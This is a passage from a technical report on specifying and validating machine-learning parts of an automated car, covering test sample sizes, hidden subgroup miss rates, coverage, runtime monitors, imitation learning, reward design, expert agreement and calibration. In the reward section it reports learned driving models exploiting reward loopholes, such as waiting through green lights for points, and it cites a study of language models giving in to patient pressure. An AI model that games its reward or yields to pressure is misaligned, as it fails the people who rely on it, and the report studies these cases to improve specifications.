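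When the test allows no misses, a single wrong label in 50,000 encounters can decide the result. A wrong label can hide a miss, as described earlier, or create one. If the labeller drew a box around a statue, a model that correctly ignores the statue fails when it should pass. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) starts from a cone detector that found 2,334 cones and missed 106, a recall of 95.66 percent. With so many results, the calculated uncertainty is tiny, so the method adds more to allow for doubts about the quality of the dataset. This is better than ignoring those doubts, but the 2,440 results aren't enough to work out how much to add, so someone has to relabel a sample and count the mistakes.

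Salako and Muhammad study logs that record when a classifier failed but not whether it raised a false alarm or missed a danger. They find that such logs can lead assessors to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when interpreted cautiously. A log of encounters should therefore record the type of every error.

The last problem is that the test sample may not resemble real use. Wiesbrock gives the example of a program that recognises 95 percent of cats and 85 percent of dogs. One tester uses 900 pictures of cats and 100 of dogs and measures an accuracy of 94 percent. Another reverses the numbers and measures 86 percent. If the sample matched the proportion of cats to dogs in Germany, the accuracy would be 90.7 percent, so neither tester measured what the customer would experience, even though both worked carefully.

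### How a good average hides a dangerous group

The same arithmetic can hide the fact that the model often misses one group of people. The table shows an imaginary test in which the example car has a million encounters.

| Group | Encounters | Missed | Missed per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults by day | 700,000 | 7 | 1 |
| Adults at night | 200,000 | 8 | 4 |
| Children by day | 80,000 | 4 | 5 |
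| Children at night | 20,000 | 20 | 100 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 39 | 3.9 |

The overall result supports, with more than 95 percent confidence, the claim that the model meets the limit of 6 missed people per 100,000. But the model misses children at night 100 times as often as adults by day. Children at night account for half of the misses, although they appear in only 2 percent of encounters. If they made up 5 percent of encounters, perhaps near a sports club, the model would miss 6.8 people per 100,000 and exceed the limit.

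A smaller test might not reveal the problem. A random sample of 50,000 encounters would include about 1,000 with children at night, and the model would have a 37 percent chance of missing none. Even with no misses, 1,000 encounters support an upper limit of only 3 in 1,000 on the miss rate. To show that the model meets the limit of 6 in 100,000 for this group, testers need about 50,000 encounters with children at night. Collecting that many through random sampling would take 2.5 million encounters, so it makes more sense to stage them or seek them out, and then to weight each group by its real frequency when calculating the overall miss rate.

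Wiesbrock gives a similar example of a system that may miss a person on a railway track at most once in 100 million cases. It could roughly meet this limit on average while missing people with dark skin 200 times as often as people with light skin. He argues that the limit must hold for each group separately. This seems right for safety in general, but by the 3/p rule, showing it would take about 300 million independent cases without a miss for each group. Engineers can rarely demonstrate such a low rate by testing recognition alone.

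Wiesbrock proposes dividing the groups until the failure rate is likely to be the same throughout each one, but he admits that nobody can do this systematically with realistic resources. For example, if the system fails more often on children in dark coats, the table's figure for "children at night" still averages them with children who are easier to recognize.

### Covering the operational design domain

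Testers can only divide encounters into groups they have thought of. Coverage measures how much of the operational design domain a test includes, for example as the share of listed combinations of weather, light and road user. A test can have high coverage and few encounters of each kind, or a huge number of encounters that are nearly all alike. Three recent proposals take different approaches to coverage.

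Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems*, list everything that can degrade a camera's image. They work in three stages:

1. Starting from an existing list of 30 causes of degradation, such as a scratched lens or low light, experts keep those that change the brightness or position of pixels. They give each cause a few states (for a scratch: none, tolerable, or bad enough to impair detection) and note which causes tend to occur together.
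2. Engineers combine the states into grids, one for each of five groups of causes: manufacturing variation, ageing, usage, environment, and interaction with the rest of the vehicle. They remove impossible combinations.
3. Each row of a grid becomes the conditions of a requirement. For example, when the car is 50 metres from a crossing, the detector shall identify pedestrians on or near it in their correct positions under the conditions in row 1, which has no degradation.

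The five grids contain 72, 36, 108, 12 and 24 situations, or 252 in total. This is manageable only because each grid combines causes from one group. For example, no situation includes both a scratched lens and low light, because a scratched lens is in the usage group and low light is in the environment group. Combining all five grids would give about 81 million situations.

This is a position paper, and its expert judgements only illustrate how the process would work. Shahbeigi and colleagues do not test a detector, and they leave the choice of the most critical situations to future work. Their example requirement does not set a tolerated miss rate. Demonstrating a miss rate of 6 in 100,000 separately in each of the 252 situations would take 12.6 million encounters in total.

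Researchers at the German Aerospace Center start from recordings instead of lists. In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) treat each recorded operating condition as a point whose coordinates are quantities such as speed and altitude. They place a smooth hill over every point, and the combined height α(x) shows how well the recordings support a new condition x:

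α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) (1 − α₂(x)) … (1 − α_N(x))

Here αᵢ(x) is the height of the hill over recorded point i, which is 1 at the point and falls towards 0 further away. A condition x belongs to the domain if α(x) reaches a threshold. The team uses held-out recordings to set the threshold so that the domain excludes no more than a chosen share of them. If engineers know that certain conditions lie outside the domain, the method shrinks the nearby hills until α(x) is well below the threshold for those conditions.

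Christensen and colleagues tested the method on artificial shapes and on two versions of an aircraft collision-avoidance system whose true domains they knew. With the threshold set to exclude 10 percent of conditions like the recorded ones, over 99 percent of the test conditions the method accepted belonged to the domain. But it recognised only 59 percent of the valid conditions for one system and 46 percent for the other, because the recordings did not cover large parts of the domain. The 10 percent applies to conditions distributed as they were in the recordings, while many of the test conditions were spread evenly over the whole range.

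They state that the method shows where data are dense, not where operation is safe. If the recordings include dangerous conditions, the domain will include them too. They haven't tested how well the method works when points are mislabelled or when operating conditions change after development. To use it at a crossing, engineers would also have to express glare or a cluttered background as numbers.

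Wiesbrock adds the frequencies that both of these approaches lack. His method starts with a structured list of what can occur in the domain, such as weather, track and signals, and divides each into classes. Engineers state how often each class occurs and how some classes depend on others. For example, fewer pedestrians go out in the rain. An algorithm then calculates the probability of every combination, and testers draw test cases according to those probabilities. Testers can also reweight existing results to match the probabilities, though this changes how much confidence the results support.

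Wiesbrock demonstrates the modelling on the surroundings of an automatic train. Engineers still have to check the probabilities against real statistics. He argues that a rough model is better than none and cites earlier experiments on a simple example. A rough model may well be good enough for an overall average, but the table for the example car shows how much an error in one small group's share can matter.

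The three methods treat rare situations differently. One example is a camera that has a badly scratched lens and has been knocked out of position by a collision. The York grid has a row for this case, so somebody has to test it. Wiesbrock's sampling would hardly ever select it. The method of Christensen and colleagues would place it outside the domain unless somebody had recorded it. To estimate a miss rate, a team needs a sample that matches real frequencies, but a grid is better for finding situations that the sample left out. It therefore seems best to use both and report their results separately.

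### Robustness tests and simulation

Robustness tests, like those of Hu and colleagues with frost and blur, measure how much performance falls in worse conditions. For the example car, testers might add blur to 1,000 recorded encounters. Comparing the same encounters with and without blur isolates its effect, which is hard to do by comparing different encounters on clear and misty days. However, adding five kinds of blur to each encounter does not produce 5,000 independent encounters, because the same people appear in all five versions. To estimate the effect on the overall miss rate, testers also need to know how often real cameras are blurred.

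Simulation creates the whole encounter, so testers can send a simulated child into the road at night a million times without endangering anyone. They also know exactly where the child is, which removes the problem of wrong labels. But a million simulated encounters without a miss are evidence only of how reliably the system recognizes simulated children. If the simulator has 50 pedestrian models, many encounters also reuse the same model, so they amount to far fewer than a million independent tests.

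Engineers can check a simulator by recreating real encounters in it and comparing the detector's output on the real and simulated images. If the detector misses the same people in both, that is good evidence that the simulator reproduces the causes of those misses. Rare misses are harder to check, because directly confirming a simulated miss rate of 6 in 100,000 would take about as many real encounters as the simulation was supposed to save. Simulation is therefore stronger evidence when it finds a failure, which engineers can then try to reproduce on a test track, than when it finds none.

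Engineers sometimes need simulation even when they have real driving data. Suppose a safety monitor makes the car brake and no accident follows. To label this as a false alarm or a correct one, engineers have to work out what would have happened without braking. Salako and Muhammad describe how engineers reconstruct this from the data logged before the car braked, sometimes modelling how other road users would have reacted. They warn that the answer depends on that model and may not be definitive. Their own calculations assume that all such labels are correct.

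### Monitors for unfamiliar inputs

Even a good test leaves out some situations the car will meet. A runtime monitor can watch for them during driving. The most common type looks for out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike the data used to train the model. When the monitor raises an alarm, the car can slow down or hand over to the driver. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) stresses that detecting these inputs is only one part of monitoring, which must also check the sensors, surroundings, data flow, and the model's speed and outputs.

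The detector may easily find a pedestrian in front of an unfamiliar kind of building but miss a half-hidden one on an ordinary street. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, therefore trained a monitor to predict whether the detector had missed anyone, rather than whether the image was unfamiliar. The monitor compares the detector's internal signals with those of DINO, a general-purpose vision model, for the same image. If the two differ strongly, it rejects the image.

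On everyday photographs, the detector found 64.3 percent of the people without the monitor. With the monitor set to a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, it found 84.5 percent of the people in the images that the monitor accepted. Three established methods for spotting unfamiliar inputs achieved 65.1 to 65.5 percent, hardly better than no monitor, which supports the distinction between unfamiliar and dangerous images. The monitor raises the figure by rejecting images in which the detector missed people, not by helping the detector find more of them, and the car still has to respond safely to the rejected images.

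The advantage nearly disappeared on unusual images. Across six sets that included sketches, cartoons and bad weather, the detector found on average 34.2 percent of the people in accepted images, compared with 32.8 percent for the best of the three established methods. On the bad-weather images, which matter far more for a car than sketches do, the figures were 71.4 and 68.3 percent. The paper's claim of large margins over other methods holds for the ordinary photographs but not for these sets.

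For detectors that use laser scanners, *TRIM* (2026) reports how false alarms increase as a monitor catches more of the detector's failures. The first three rows give figures for its strongest version.

| Share of failures caught | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| 50 percent | 24 percent |
| 90 percent | 64 percent |
| 95 percent | 76 percent |
| 99 percent (all versions) | 92 to 95 percent |

A monitor that raised alarms at random 99 percent of the time would also catch 99 percent of failures, so the last row is only slightly better than guessing. Even with 90 percent of failures caught, a car that slowed down at every alarm would slow down most of the time. Using several successive frames helped only a little, reducing the false-alarm rate from 54 to 50 percent with 80 percent of failures caught.

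*Taming Silent Failures* reports much better results. Its monitor caught 29 of 31 failures and raised no false alarms in 100 normal scenarios, but these samples are small. Catching 29 of 31 shows, with 95 percent confidence, only that the monitor catches at least about 81 percent of failures, and the paper puts the upper limit on false alarms at 3.6 percent. The results are not directly comparable with those of *TRIM*, because the paper counts scenarios and the monitor's developers tuned it using both normal and difficult data.

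A monitor also needs its own test, which takes a lot of data. Suppose the example car's camera model misses someone in 60 of 100,000 encounters, and the team hopes that a monitor catches 90 percent of these misses, leaving 6. The smallest test that could show this catch rate with 95 percent confidence includes 29 misses, and the monitor must catch all of them. Collecting 29 misses would take about 48,000 encounters, almost as many as testing the camera and monitor together. Testers can stage failures to save time, but then they need evidence that the staged failures resemble real ones.

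### Why engineers find monitors hard to specify

Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023), in *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*, interviewed ten people who work on critical applications of machine learning, mostly in the car industry. Five had trouble defining what a monitor should measure and what its limits should be. They were especially unsure how a model's confidence score relates to whether its answer is correct. Four could see only the model's inputs and outputs. One of these four said the supplier would not reveal the details for commercial reasons.

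Computing power is another constraint, since cars have little to spare. One interviewee said that passing detections through a second check lowers the share of real objects that the system reports. Another objected to relying on the monitor for safety, saying "it should be the combination of the two that makes up safety".

*Challenges in Specifying Safety-Critical Systems with AI-Components* (Malleswaran and Dinakaran, 2022), the master's thesis behind the study, reports that interview participants disagreed about what runtime monitoring is for. Some wanted to check that sensor noise stays within its assumed limits, while others mainly wanted to collect unusual situations for further training. A monitor designed to collect data can report an unusual situation hours later, but one that protects a pedestrian has to leave enough time to brake. The thesis describes how safety engineers divide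 the available time between detecting a fault and reacting to it. If the example car's monitor takes 0.2 seconds, the car travels another 2.8 metres before it can respond.

The thesis and the paper draw on the same ten interviews, which are too few to show how common these problems are. But the difficulties they describe arise in writing any requirement on recognition, and anyone specifying a monitor has to answer much the same questions as someone specifying the camera model.

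## Specifying and validating behaviour that must be learned

Even if a car's camera model detected every pedestrian, the car would still have to decide how to respond to a man standing at the kerb. It has to predict whether he will step out, choose whether to give way and, if it slows down, avoid alarming the driver behind. No complete rule exists for any of these tasks. For example, "slow down if he looks at the road" fails because people also look at the road while waiting for a bus, and some step out without looking.

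Competent people often disagree about such cases. For *PSI* (2021), a dataset of real encounters between cars and pedestrians, 74 annotators judged frame by frame whether each pedestrian meant to cross. In many encounters, more than half of them failed to agree at some point. The dataset keeps all the answers, so developers can see where the annotators were split and where they were unanimous.

What the annotators are asked also matters. *Pedestrian Crossing Intent Prediction via Psychological Features and Transformer Fusion* (Ashayer, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the intention to cross, a decision in someone's mind, from being on the road later, which anyone can observe. A pedestrian who waits only because a car keeps coming intends to cross but does not step out. A requirement has to state whether the predictor must estimate intention or later presence on the road. Emergency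 braking depends on whether the pedestrian will step out, while giving way depends on intention, since the car should give way to a pedestrian who is waiting for it.

Engineers can specify learned behaviour through demonstrations, a numerical reward, or people's judgements of alternatives.

### Demonstrations

In imitation learning, engineers record competent drivers and train a model to reproduce the drivers' actions. The simplest form, behaviour cloning, is supervised learning with the driver's action as the ground truth. Demonstrations can capture skills that are hard to put into words. *Physical AI* gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup.

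Recorded demonstrations don't show how to recover from mistakes that the demonstrators never made. Suppose every recorded driver began slowing at least 40 metres before an occupied crossing, and the model begins slightly late. At 30 metres it is still doing 50 km/h, a situation that no recording contains, and its next action may make things worse. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026), an experiment in a widely used driving simulator, therefore treats a low error on recorded drives as necessary but not sufficient evidence that a model can drive. Testers also need closed-loop tests, in which the model's own actions determine what it encounters next. One way to supply the missing examples is to let the model drive and have an expert show what to do in the situations it gets into.

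Demonstrations also don't show why the driver acted. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) discusses models that rely on features that accompany an expert's action without causing it. If the recorded drivers usually braked for pedestrians at the same time as the car in the next lane, a model might learn to brake when that car's brake lights come on. It would then do well on the recordings but fail to brake for a pedestrian when no other cars are around.

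A recording of a driver who stopped doesn't show whether slowing to walking pace would also have been acceptable. *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026) generates alternative paths for each recorded scene and scores them on six components. This helps, but somebody has to define the scores, so the demonstrations are no longer the whole specification.

Demonstrators make mistakes. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) notes that a policy that perfectly imitates imperfect demonstrations can still perform badly. If a third of the recorded drivers failed to give way, a car trained on their driving may also fail to give way. A requirement based on demonstrations should therefore state who drove, where, and which drives the team excluded.

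### Rewards

In reinforcement learning, the model tries actions, usually in a simulator, and receives points for the results. Training adjusts the model to collect as many points as possible, so the reward function, the formula for awarding points, is the specification.

Suppose the example car gets 1 point per metre travelled, and hitting a pedestrian loses it 1,000 points and ends the drive. (All figures for the car are illustrative.) A car that sets out on a 5-kilometre trip and hits someone halfway scores 2,500 − 1,000 = 1,500 points. A car that stays parked scores 0, so under this reward it is better to drive and hit a pedestrian halfway than not to drive.

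Some published reward functions have the same fault. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) found that seven of the nine they examined scored crashing halfway through a trip higher than staying parked.

They then calculated how many crashes each reward would tolerate. A reward is indifferent between driving and staying parked when

p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash) = G(parked)

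Here G is the total score for a trip and p is the proportion of trips that succeed. With a penalty of 100,000 points, the example car scores −97,500 for a crash halfway and 5,000 for a completed trip, so p is 0.951. That is 19.5 successful trips for every crash, or one pedestrian hit every 100 kilometres. Any car that does better than this scores more on average than a parked one.

Under even the strictest of the nine published rewards, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as a rough estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 or 17 and still count as acceptable. One of the nine came from work on a racing game, which Knox and colleagues say should not be held to real-world standards, and all nine date from 2021 or earlier. But the calculation takes minutes and would reveal the same fault in a current reward.

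A larger penalty can instead teach the car to stay still. Limiting collisions to one per million kilometres would require a penalty of a billion points. Early in training, when the model constantly hits people, the easiest way to avoid the penalty is not to move, and it may never learn to drive. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a model that already drives fairly well, or raising the penalty gradually during training.

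A learned system is also not penalised for effects that its reward leaves out. If the reward doesn't account for the driver behind, for example, the car can brake sharply without penalty. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists terms that developers have added for such purposes, including a penalty for braking and a small bonus for every moment without a collision. The bonus needs care, because on its own it would reward a car for staying parked indefinitely.

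Models often learn to exploit such loopholes during training. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) describes a case involving Roach, a popular learned driving system for the CARLA simulator. Roach's reward gives points for driving at the right speed, which is zero at a red light. Lights in CARLA are red for a long time and green only briefly, so the model sometimes learned to wait through a green light to collect more points at the next red one. In many training runs it eventually stopped doing this, but the finished model still slowed down as it approached green lights.

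Developers often call this reward hacking, but Knox and colleagues consider the term unfair because the model has correctly optimised a flawed specification. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends recording measures of the real task separately from the reward. In *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026), for example, an early version of the simulated drivers scored well on a speed-related reward because most of the vehicles had stalled. Separate checks on how many vehicles were stationary and how fast the rest were going revealed this.

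Jaeger and colleagues replaced Roach's reward with a simpler one. The car earns points only for completing its route. Minor violations such as speeding reduce the points, and a collision ends the drive. Since a route has only 100 percent to complete, waiting at a light earns nothing. Their results use CARLA's driving score, which combines the share of the route completed with penalties for infractions:

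| Reward | Small training batches | Batches four times larger |
|---|---|---|
| Roach's original reward | 34 | 2 |
| Route completion only | 21 | 38 |

The loophole-free reward was worse under the usual training settings and better only with larger batches. A later version, trained on 30 times as much data, scored 64. A hand-written program scored 73, but it had information about the test scenarios that no real car would have. The simple reward also closely follows the benchmark's own score, so it inherits any mistake in how the benchmark weighs a collision against a delay.

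The same caution applies when developers train a model first by imitation and then with a reward. *ExploreVLA* (Sheng et al., 2026) reports that adding the second stage raised the overall score on a driving benchmark from 88.50 to 90.36. Most component scores improved, but the collision-avoidance score barely changed, from 98.74 to 98.81. Because the reward included the benchmark's overall score, the gain shows that the training worked but isn't independent evidence that a higher score means better driving.

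### Comparative judgements

Knox and colleagues note that people find it hard to score a drive consistently, but can sometimes easily say which of two drives is better. Engineers can collect such comparisons and train a model on them to produce the behaviour people prefer.

The largest recent example for unusual situations comes from Waymo, which operates driverless taxis. In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) selected 4,021 short driving segments showing situations that make up less than 0.03 percent of ordinary driving. For each critical moment, a model proposed up to 64 paths for the next five seconds, and software reduced these to a varied set of usually fewer than 12. A trained rater then chose three, including at least one good path, and scored each from 0 to 10.

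Each path starts with 10 points. The rater deducts 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for unnecessary braking or inefficiency. Raters can deduct more when a path has several faults. As described, a path with a single safety fault scores 8, the same as one that brakes unnecessarily and is inefficient. Both scores are above the minimum of 6 for a path to count as safe and feasible. This scale may work well for ranking models, but a safety requirement should not let comfort offset danger.

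Raters judge only the options they see. They also watch a diagram at a desk, so they may not notice what would alarm a driver 15 metres behind. They compare each path with recorded traffic, which cannot react to the car. To learn what would alarm the driver behind, it would be better to ask people who were following the car.

### Requirements hidden in labels and categories

All three methods depend on categories that somebody chose, such as "waiting" and "about to cross". *Applying a Requirements-Focused Agile Management Approach for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (Romao, Araújo and colleagues, 2026) describes a trained model as behaving like a specification learned from data, and notes that it can be wrong even when the code is correct. Choosing the categories is therefore part of writing the requirements, as is writing the labelling instructions.

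A Brazilian government project shows how easily this goes unrecorded. A team built a model to sort citizens' proposals by theme for the national public participation platform, which has received over 60,000 of them. Ferreira, Steinmacher and colleagues (2026), in *Requirements Nobody Wrote Down*, reconstructed 15 months of the project from 43 documents and other records, then interviewed six participants. They found 95 requirements and criteria in the records, but the team had stated only 38 of them (40 percent) in an issue tracker or meeting note.

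| Type | Found | Formalised |
|---|---|---|
| What the system should do | 21 | 13 |
| How well it should do it | 12 | 6 |
| When to accept a result | 23 | 13 |
| How to evaluate it | 22 | 6 |
| What would make the project a success | 17 | 0 |

The most important requirement was the list of themes, but nobody was clearly responsible for it. One list passed through several hands before being rejected. The team then adopted a vocabulary that the federal administration already used, and this choice determined what counted as a correct answer. The director of the body that had requested the platform said this vocabulary was only the best available at the time, and called it the language of the administration rather than the citizen.

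The acceptance criteria were just as vague. One participant expected "a high hit rate" but said the team had never defined one. Experts who examined a sample thought the results were still far from good enough, but didn't say how good they needed to be. Ferreira and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had checked whether the classifications were useful to their intended users.

The 40 percent figure is approximate because the researchers decided what counted as one requirement, and they acknowledge that others might have divided the material differently. Including the 21 additional requirements and criteria from the interviews would lower the share to about a third. The lead researcher was also a member of the team, which gave access to the records but made the study less independent. The study covers a single case, which was not safety-critical.

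A team working on the example car could still make the same mistake. If its labellers mark everyone who stands still as "waiting", including people who have paused to let a car pass, the predictor will learn to classify people who want to cross as "waiting", and the car will drive past them. The team can guard against this by writing each category down as a requirement, with an owner, examples of difficult cases, and a reason for the choice.

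### Scenario tests with acceptable ranges

Since a scenario can have several good outcomes, a test should accept a range of behaviour instead of one correct action. For the example car, approaching at 50 km/h, the ranges might be:

| Scenario | Acceptable behaviour |
|---|---|
| An adult at the kerb is looking at the car | It starts slowing between 50 and 35 metres away, at no more than 3 m/s² |
| An adult at a bus stop has their back to the road | Anything between holding 50 km/h and slowing to 40 |
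| A child is running towards the kerb | It is below 30 km/h by the time it is 15 metres away |
| Another car is following 15 metres behind | It meets the limit for the pedestrian, and if possible the driver behind never has to brake harder than 4 m/s² |

The first row has an upper limit because a car that starts to slow 100 metres away may confuse both the pedestrian and the driver behind.

*Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (Alenezi, 2026) formally defines this kind of specification as a set of evaluation cases, several measures, and a threshold for each measure. The system is acceptable if it meets every threshold. As in tests of recognition, the procedure must also limit the probability of accepting an unacceptable system. This makes a learned requirement testable, but the guarantee depends on the quality of the evaluation cases and thresholds.

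A model can also be evaluated by how far its path is from the one a human driver took. Xu and colleagues compared this distance with their raters' scores for 19 submitted models and found only a mild relationship. One model was among the closest to the human drives but was rated much lower than most of the others, and the opposite was true of another.

Their own measure therefore gives a model's path the same score as a rated path if it stays within a set distance of that path. For a car at 50 km/h, the permitted difference along the road is 4 metres after three seconds and 7.2 metres after five. This is too generous at a crossing. If the best-rated path stops 1 metre before the crossing, a path that stops 2 metres onto it differs by only 3 metres and can get the same score. Testers should check the rule "stop before the crossing" separately and exactly.

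### Expert judgement and agreement

Experts have to judge whether the driving was considerate. They should not know whether a person, the current software or a new version was driving, because their opinion of the software may influence their verdicts. Each expert should also judge alone before discussing a case with the others.

At least two experts should judge a share of the same encounters, so that the team can measure how far they agree. The percentage of matching answers is misleading when most of the driving is good. Suppose two experts each call 90 percent of encounters acceptable, and their answers match in 90 percent of cases. By chance alone they would match in 0.9² + 0.1² = 82 percent. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

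κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, so 0.44 is much less impressive than 90 percent. If the experts cannot agree more than this, the requirement probably needs clearer instructions or a wider acceptable range.

Medicine has more experience with this than driving does. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), simulated emergency patients pressured 19 language models, and two clinicians independently judged whether the model had given in. Across 95 conversations, one clinician judged that the model had given in 45.3 percent of the time and the other 44.2 percent, with a kappa of 0.936. This agreement is unusually high, perhaps because whether the model gave in is close to a question of fact. Kappa was slightly lower, at 0.895, for whether the model had rejected the request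 appropriately.

Other studies give weaker evidence of agreement. In *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026), which tested decisions about cancer treatment, two oncologists agreed on 22 of 25 shared items, with a kappa of 0.757. With so few items, the true rate of agreement could be from about 69 to 97 percent. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) counts two physicians as agreeing if their ratings are within one point. On a five-point scale, two people choosing at random would agree by that definition 52 percent of the time.

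Using an AI model as the judge would be cheaper. In *SycoEval-EM*, a panel of three models matched the clinicians almost perfectly on whether a model had given in. But *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study in which the ratings of over 400 physicians differed substantially from those of AI judges, and another in which the best of five judges matched clinicians on only some of 11 criteria. It recommends validating an AI judge separately for each criterion, which seems right for driving too, because a model that reliably detects hard braking may still judge courtesy poorly.

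The same experts can compare the software with competent people. Testers record experienced drivers in the same scenarios and mix those recordings with recordings of the software before the experts see them. As with recognition, software that makes mistakes as often as people do may still be less safe, so the experts also need to rate how severe each mistake is.

*First, do NOHARM* (2025), a medical benchmark of 100 core cases used to test 45 language models, has a useful design for this. Specialists rated many possible actions in each case, marked some as acceptable alternatives, and counted the harm of omitting a necessary action as well as that of taking a wrong one. At the crossing, failing to slow for a child is such an omission, and a test that scored only what the car did could miss it.

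### Calibration

The predictor outputs a probability, which no single encounter can show to be wrong. It is well calibrated if, of all the people it gives a 2 percent chance of stepping out, about 2 percent do.

Suppose the predictor estimates a 2 percent chance that a person will step out in each of 5,000 encounters. If it is well calibrated, about 100 people should step out. If 200 do, the real frequency is 4 percent and the predictor understates the risk by half. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, because if the encounters are independent and the predictor is well calibrated, between about 80 and 120 people would step out in 95 percent of such tests. The braking rule described earlier applies when the estimate is above 0.2, so if the predictor understates every risk by half, the car brakes only when the real probability is above 0.4.

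Engineers should check who stepped out before doubling the estimates to correct them. The 200 might be 90 of 4,500 adults and 110 of 500 children. The estimate would then have been right for adults, but the real figure for children would be 22 percent. Doubling would make the adults' estimate twice the real figure and still understate the children's risk by a factor of more than five.

Besides being well calibrated, a predictor must give higher estimates to pedestrians who step out than to those who don't. If 4 percent of pedestrians step out and it gives everyone a 4 percent chance, it is perfectly calibrated but cannot help the car choose when to slow down. Developers often measure how well a predictor separates the two groups with AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen person who crosses gets a higher estimate than one who doesn't. *MTF-Net* (2026), a model that predicts pedestrians'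 intentions, uses AUC to decide when to stop training. But halving every estimate leaves AUC unchanged, so AUC cannot show whether the estimates are well calibrated.

A low average calibration error can also hide a problem at the probabilities that matter. *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty* (2026) reports average errors below 10 percent even before correction. But when the predicted probability was between 0.2 and 0.4, drivers changed lanes noticeably more often than predicted. A car with a braking threshold of 0.2 would rely on predictions in that range.

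Ashayer and colleagues published one of the few recent evaluations of pedestrian prediction that report calibration. They tested their model on two versions of the PSI dataset. On the first, with 110 videos, it was right in 88 percent of cases and identified 84 percent of the pedestrians labelled as crossing. On the second, which has 204 more varied videos, overall accuracy fell to 73 percent. These figures measure agreement with annotators' judgements rather than with whether pedestrians actually stepped out. Some of the model's inputs also come from the annotators' written explanations, which a car on the road would not have.

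The paper describes the model as nearly calibrated on the first version, but its figures are hard to reconcile. The reported calibration error, the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies, is 0.36. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, is 0.093. If both use the same probabilities, the Brier score cannot be smaller than the square of the calibration error, which is 0.13. The paper also reports a calibration error of 0.05, based on the model's confidence in whichever answer it chose. An error of 5 percentage points is good for a yes-or-no answer but large compared with a 2 percent risk. Anyone using such a model for braking should ask for the predicted and observed frequencies at each level of probability.

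### Should a learned requirement carry a safety claim?

One view is that safety should not depend on learned behaviour. A safety claim needs a standard that evidence could contradict, but a different panel might reverse a verdict on whether driving is considerate. Nobody knows how the model will behave in situations unlike its training examples, and a good average rating could distract from a rare but deadly mistake. On this view, recognition, the braking rule and an enforcement layer should keep people safe, and the learned behaviour should only make the drive smoother and quicker.

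The braking rule can act too late, for example when someone steps out 15 metres ahead of the example car. If the predictor had warned the car early enough for it to slow from 50 to 40 km/h, it could have stopped in 13.3 metres. The pedestrian's safety then depends on the prediction, even if no safety requirement covers it. Without such a requirement, nobody would have to provide evidence of how well the predictor works.

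Engineers could avoid relying on the prediction by using a rule that the car must slow to 40 km/h whenever anyone is within 3 metres of a crossing. For some streets, this may be the best answer. But the car would also slow for everyone waiting at a bus stop beside a crossing, and the rule still wouldn't protect someone who stepped out 10 metres ahead. The disagreement is therefore partly about how much delay people will accept to avoid depending on a learned prediction.

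A team can find out whether the learned requirement needs a safety claim by assuming the worst about the predictor. It calculates how often the car would hit someone if every estimate were 0, and how often another car would run into it from behind if every estimate were 1. The requirement needs a safety claim only if at least one of these rates is too high.

In that case, the claim should be about countable outcomes. For example, the predictor might have to give an estimate above 0.2 for at least 95 percent of the people who step out within 2 seconds, with separate results for children and adults. A safety claim about the driver behind should limit how hard that driver has to brake, and passengers and other drivers can still rate whether the braking was alarming. Crash rates for whole vehicles can support such a claim later, but they cannot show whether the result is due to the predictor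 or some other part of the car.

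## Combining the three kinds of requirement in one system

A pedestrian at a crossing is safe only if the car recognises them, predicts what they will do and brakes in time. A failure at any one of these steps can injure someone, so engineers have to set a limit on the rate of dangerous failures for the whole car and then divide it among the parts.

### Dividing the error budget

Suppose the example car may have at most 10 dangerous failures in 100,000 encounters. All figures for the car are illustrative. A dangerous failure is an encounter in which the car does not brake in time for somebody in its path, whether or not it hits them. The last column of the table uses the earlier sample-size formula at 95 percent confidence.

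| Part | Share per 100,000 encounters | What counts as a failure | Failure-free encounters needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | 6 | The car misses the person or recognises them too late | 50,000 |
| Learned prediction | 3 | The predictor underestimates the danger, even with correct positions | 100,000 |
| Rule layer and brakes | 1 | The car does not brake as the rule requires, even with correct inputs | 300,000 |

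The phrases about correct inputs prevent one part's errors from being counted in another part's share. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) separates two safety analyses in the same way. One covers errors in the system's model of the world that could lead to hazardous decisions, and the other covers decisions that would be undesirable even if that model were perfect.

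Adding the shares gives an upper bound on the car's failure rate:

P(A or B or C) ≤ P(A) + P(B) + P(C)

The 10 failures make at most 10 encounters dangerous. The total is 10 if each failure happens in a different encounter. It is lower if, for example, the camera model and the predictor both fail in the same encounter on a dark street, because the sum counts that encounter twice. This bound holds whether or not the failures are independent, which is useful because darkness and rain tend to affect several parts of the system at once.

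But the bound covers only dangerous encounters in which at least one part fails its requirement. Two errors that are tolerable separately can be dangerous together. A braking threshold of 19.7 metres is enough if the distance reading is 0.5 metres too long, or if the car is doing 51 km/h when the speed reading is 50 km/h. If both errors occur at once, the threshold has to be 20.1 metres. Engineers therefore have to set the limits on such errors jointly, or leave a margin for the worst combination.

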